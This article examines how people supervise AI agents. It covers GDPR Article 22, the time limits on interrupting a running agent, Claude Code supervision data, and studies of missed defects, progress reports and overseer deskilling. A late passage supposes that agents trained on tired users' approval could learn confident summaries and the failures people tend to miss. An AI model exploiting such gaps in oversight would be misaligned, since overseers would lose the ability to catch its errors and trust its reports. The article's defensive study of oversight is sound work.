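Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

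Flagging a complaint for the safety team is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer. If the firm also let the agent refuse compensation claims by itself, Article 22 might well apply. Having the clerk click "approve" on each refusal might not change that, because European data protection authorities have advised that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

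The rule could still change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier as part of a wider revision of the EU's digital laws. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree on a new text.

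## Watching and interrupting instead of approving

The agent settles every decision except the 40 that reach the clerk, however well the firm chooses those 40. The firm can still put her on the loop to watch the rest, but a mistake then keeps spreading until she notices it and stops the agent.

### Four steps and a deadline

To stop a mistake, the clerk has to notice that something is off, understand what the agent is doing, decide whether to intervene, and act. She succeeds only if

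time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the agent starts emailing 5,000 customers a warning about the wrong toaster, at 100 emails a minute. The clerk looks at its screen every 20 minutes, so on average she sees the emails 10 minutes after they start. She needs three minutes to work out that the model number is wrong, one minute to decide, and half a minute to stop the agent. By then, 1,450 customers have the wrong warning. At 1,000 emails a minute, the agent would finish in five minutes. She would have to look at the screen within the first 30 seconds to stop even the last few emails, and the chance of that is 2.5%.

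Thinking faster would hardly help the clerk, because most of the delay comes before she looks. An alarm at the start of any bulk email would cut that delay to seconds. The firm could also hold every bulk email for 30 minutes. Even if the clerk had just looked away when the hold began, she would see the email within 20 minutes and stop it four and a half minutes later, before any copies went out. If she were at lunch for the whole hold, the email would go out with any mistakes in it, whereas an approval request would stop the work until she returned.

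Some harm happens too fast for any supervisor to stop. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that failures lasting only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. An agent can delete a folder or send out a customer list in under a second. Watching can't prevent that, so the firm has to limit the agent's access or require approval beforehand.

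A misreading usually leaves more time to intervene. The agent could leave out near misses for weeks before a loose handle scalds someone, but nothing on the screen would prompt the clerk to act. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the plane fell thousands of feet. A daily message that says "2,000 complaints processed, no errors" could reassure the clerk in the same way.

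### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

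Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people monitor the work and step in when necessary instead of approving each action. That would be good news, because experienced users would still be supervising the work.

But experienced users may interrupt more because they have more to interrupt. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while someone who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt to stop it. Longer turns would also raise the rate. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn, and the chance per minute stays the same, making turns 84% longer would raise that to 9% even if the user were no more vigilant. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer new users toward approval.

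The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Many beginners will never use it that heavily.

A rising interruption rate is not a reliable sign of good supervision. People supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct Claude in only about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many mistakes they let through. Inside Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

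A laboratory experiment comes closer to testing whether experience helps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

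Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but the groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result still suggests that expertise in the work matters more than experience with the tool, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding about expertise and success with Claude Code.

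Dissanayake and colleagues also found that activity is a poor measure of attention. On tasks where participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. On tasks where they missed it, the figure was 43%. A firm that counted the clerk's clicks or interruptions could mistake careful supervision for idleness.

### When the agent stops itself

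Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

These stops make supervision easier, since the user doesn't have to notice a problem first. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent's questions also can't replace interruptions, because a supervisor can catch mistakes the agent wouldn't ask about because it is sure it's right.

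The length of a turn affects what a supervisor can do. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake, understand it and intervene, but people can usually correct the result of such a short turn afterwards. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

Most actions also leave time for a correction. In a sample of nearly a million actions taken through Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Claude classified the sample without seeing everything that happened before or after each action. People were less involved in harder work, having some part in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

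### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge mainly argues that automation takes away the work that keeps operators able to step in. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching for rare problems and taking over when one occurs.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults unaided, and wanted automatic alarms to do it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

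Taking over is harder still, because an operator needs a mental picture of the process, including what just happened and what is likely to happen next. Some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has no time for that, and may also be out of practice, even though an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

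Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and considers more factors, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. The clerk can't check the agent's work on 250 complaints an hour as it happens, but she can ask whether a list with no near misses makes sense.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI program, which then failed. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively processing the system's answer.

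Kaber and Endsley looked for a better way to divide the work. Thirty students had to eliminate moving targets before the targets reached the centre of a screen, under ten arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. At random moments in some trials, the automation failed and the students had to take over for a minute. To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the students what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next.

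In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), students handled the most targets while the automation worked if they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. But when the automation failed, people had more trouble recovering if they had not been involved in carrying out the task. The arrangement that gets the most done while the automation works may therefore prepare people poorly for its failure.

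People can also watch a machine closely and still misunderstand what it is doing. SA Technologies, a human-factors company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the aircraft was following its instructions exactly, much as the complaints agent does when it flags only injuries.

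Unlike an aircraft, an agent can usually stop safely. The firm can have it pause when an alarm goes off, so the clerk can take 15 minutes to work out what has happened. This removes much of the time pressure that worried Bainbridge, but problems that set off no alarm are still hard to notice.

### What a progress report should show

A good progress report can shorten the time the clerk needs to notice and understand a problem. Many agents instead show a long record of their actions, such as "opened complaint 614" and "searched repair records". She could read hundreds of these lines without learning that the agent was leaving out near misses. A more useful report would fit on half a page:

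| What the report shows | Example |
|---|---|
| The current reading of the task | "I am flagging complaints in which a product injured someone." |
| Assumptions | "I treated a loose part as a quality problem if nobody was hurt." |
| Evidence set aside or not found | "I gave no weight to 12 unsigned complaints. I found no repair records for three of the heaters." |
| The next irreversible step | "At 3 p.m. I will email the owners of 40 toasters." |

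The clerk could spot the misreading from the first line alone, and she can see from the last line how long she has to stop the email. The agent should also attach a few complaints that it nearly flagged, because it can list only the assumptions it has identified. If one of these complaints is about the loose kettle handle, she can recognize the mistake even if the agent hasn't.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these elements in three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, people used the ordinary action record of Magentic-UI, the research system that lets users edit an agent's plan. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and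 only three of the six people affected noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent could not find. However, the tasks differed between the kinds of summary, and the researchers had made the summaries by hand.

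In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their overall accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were *more* confident that the agent was right. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a tidy report, like a neat plan, can reassure people without making them better judges.

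The clerk therefore needs something to check as well as something to read. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed hidden defects often ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. If the report says that the agent treats loose parts as quality problems, she can check this by opening three complaints about loose parts, whereas rereading complaints about burns would not show how the agent handles loose parts.

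A report also depends on the agent's own account of its work. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. Ordinary software could do some of this, for example by confirming that the agent searched for the heaters' repair records.

### Whether supervision wears away skill

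A report helps the clerk only if she can still recognize a dangerous fault. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned their skills by running the process manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work. People who delegate the work use these abilities less often, so they become worse at overseeing it.

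Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate agents on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss. The risk is plausible, but they present it as a potential problem and don't measure it.

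The evidence for skill loss is a mixture of measurements and personal impressions. One of the clearest measurements comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI in other procedures. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

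Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. This evidence measures brain activity during assisted work, not how well people write without help. People may work less hard when they have help without losing the ability to write alone.

Much of the other evidence is self-report. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, a graduate student who generated all their code with AI said "my coding skills are getting rusty". People may well notice a real decline, but they may also confuse being out of practice with losing a skill, or blame AI for something else. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test AI users working without AI at the start and again months later, and compare them with similar people who had not used it.

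Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorize a series of steps. That is a good reason to think supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time.

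### Keeping the supervisor able to step in

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their position paper offers a long list of proposals, many taken from earlier research, without testing them. Other studies have tested some of these ideas, though rarely with people who supervise agents for a living.

| Proposal | What the clerk would do | Evidence |
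|---|---|---|
| Friction at chosen points | Record her own answer before she sees the agent's | Veterinary radiologists who did this agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong |
| Interfaces that restore awareness | Read a short report of assumptions before she steps in | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found faster error detection but no meaningful gain in accuracy |
| Rotation | Alternate between supervising and other work | In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment, people noticed more automation failures after briefly doing the task themselves |
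| Unaided practice | Regularly read complaints without the agent | Bainbridge recommended a version of this in 1983, but its effect on people who supervise AI agents is unknown |

Rotating supervisors adds handover time. If each new supervisor needs 15 minutes to work out what the agent has been doing and then watches for 30 minutes, the firm pays for 45 minutes of staff time to get 30 minutes of supervision. A good progress report could shorten the handover.

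Another proposal is to plant errors, which can show whether a supervisor is paying attention. Bainbridge cautioned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. One obvious mistake also may not keep people alert for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two, though these numbers are small.

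The two new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise and to check whether an agent's style changes as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. Reviewers could also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by opening extra files without reading them.

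The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people have limited attention, and selective supervision may use it better. A clerk who clicks through 200 approval requests a day gets little practice in judgment and catches few mistakes. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it opposes rules requiring approval of every action.

Selective supervision works better if the system can identify where it is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation called READY in which two systems' accuracy on their own differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 2,000 complaints a day, the first would need 784 reviews and the second 592, a difference of more than six hours of work at two minutes per review.

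Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since they too want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, and they suggest reviewing related actions together. The remaining dispute is whether someone who rarely steps in will still be good at it. Selective supervision could work well for a year while the clerk's knowledge of the products fades, and the firm might not find out until she missed something serious. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the greatest investment in training.

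The firm can guard against this without going back to constant approval. The clerk already reads a random sample of unflagged complaints to estimate what the agent misses. She can stay in practice by adding some flagged ones and judging each complaint before she sees what the agent did with it. This might not be enough practice to keep her good at recognizing rare faults, which the firm could check by including a few old complaints whose causes its engineers have since confirmed.
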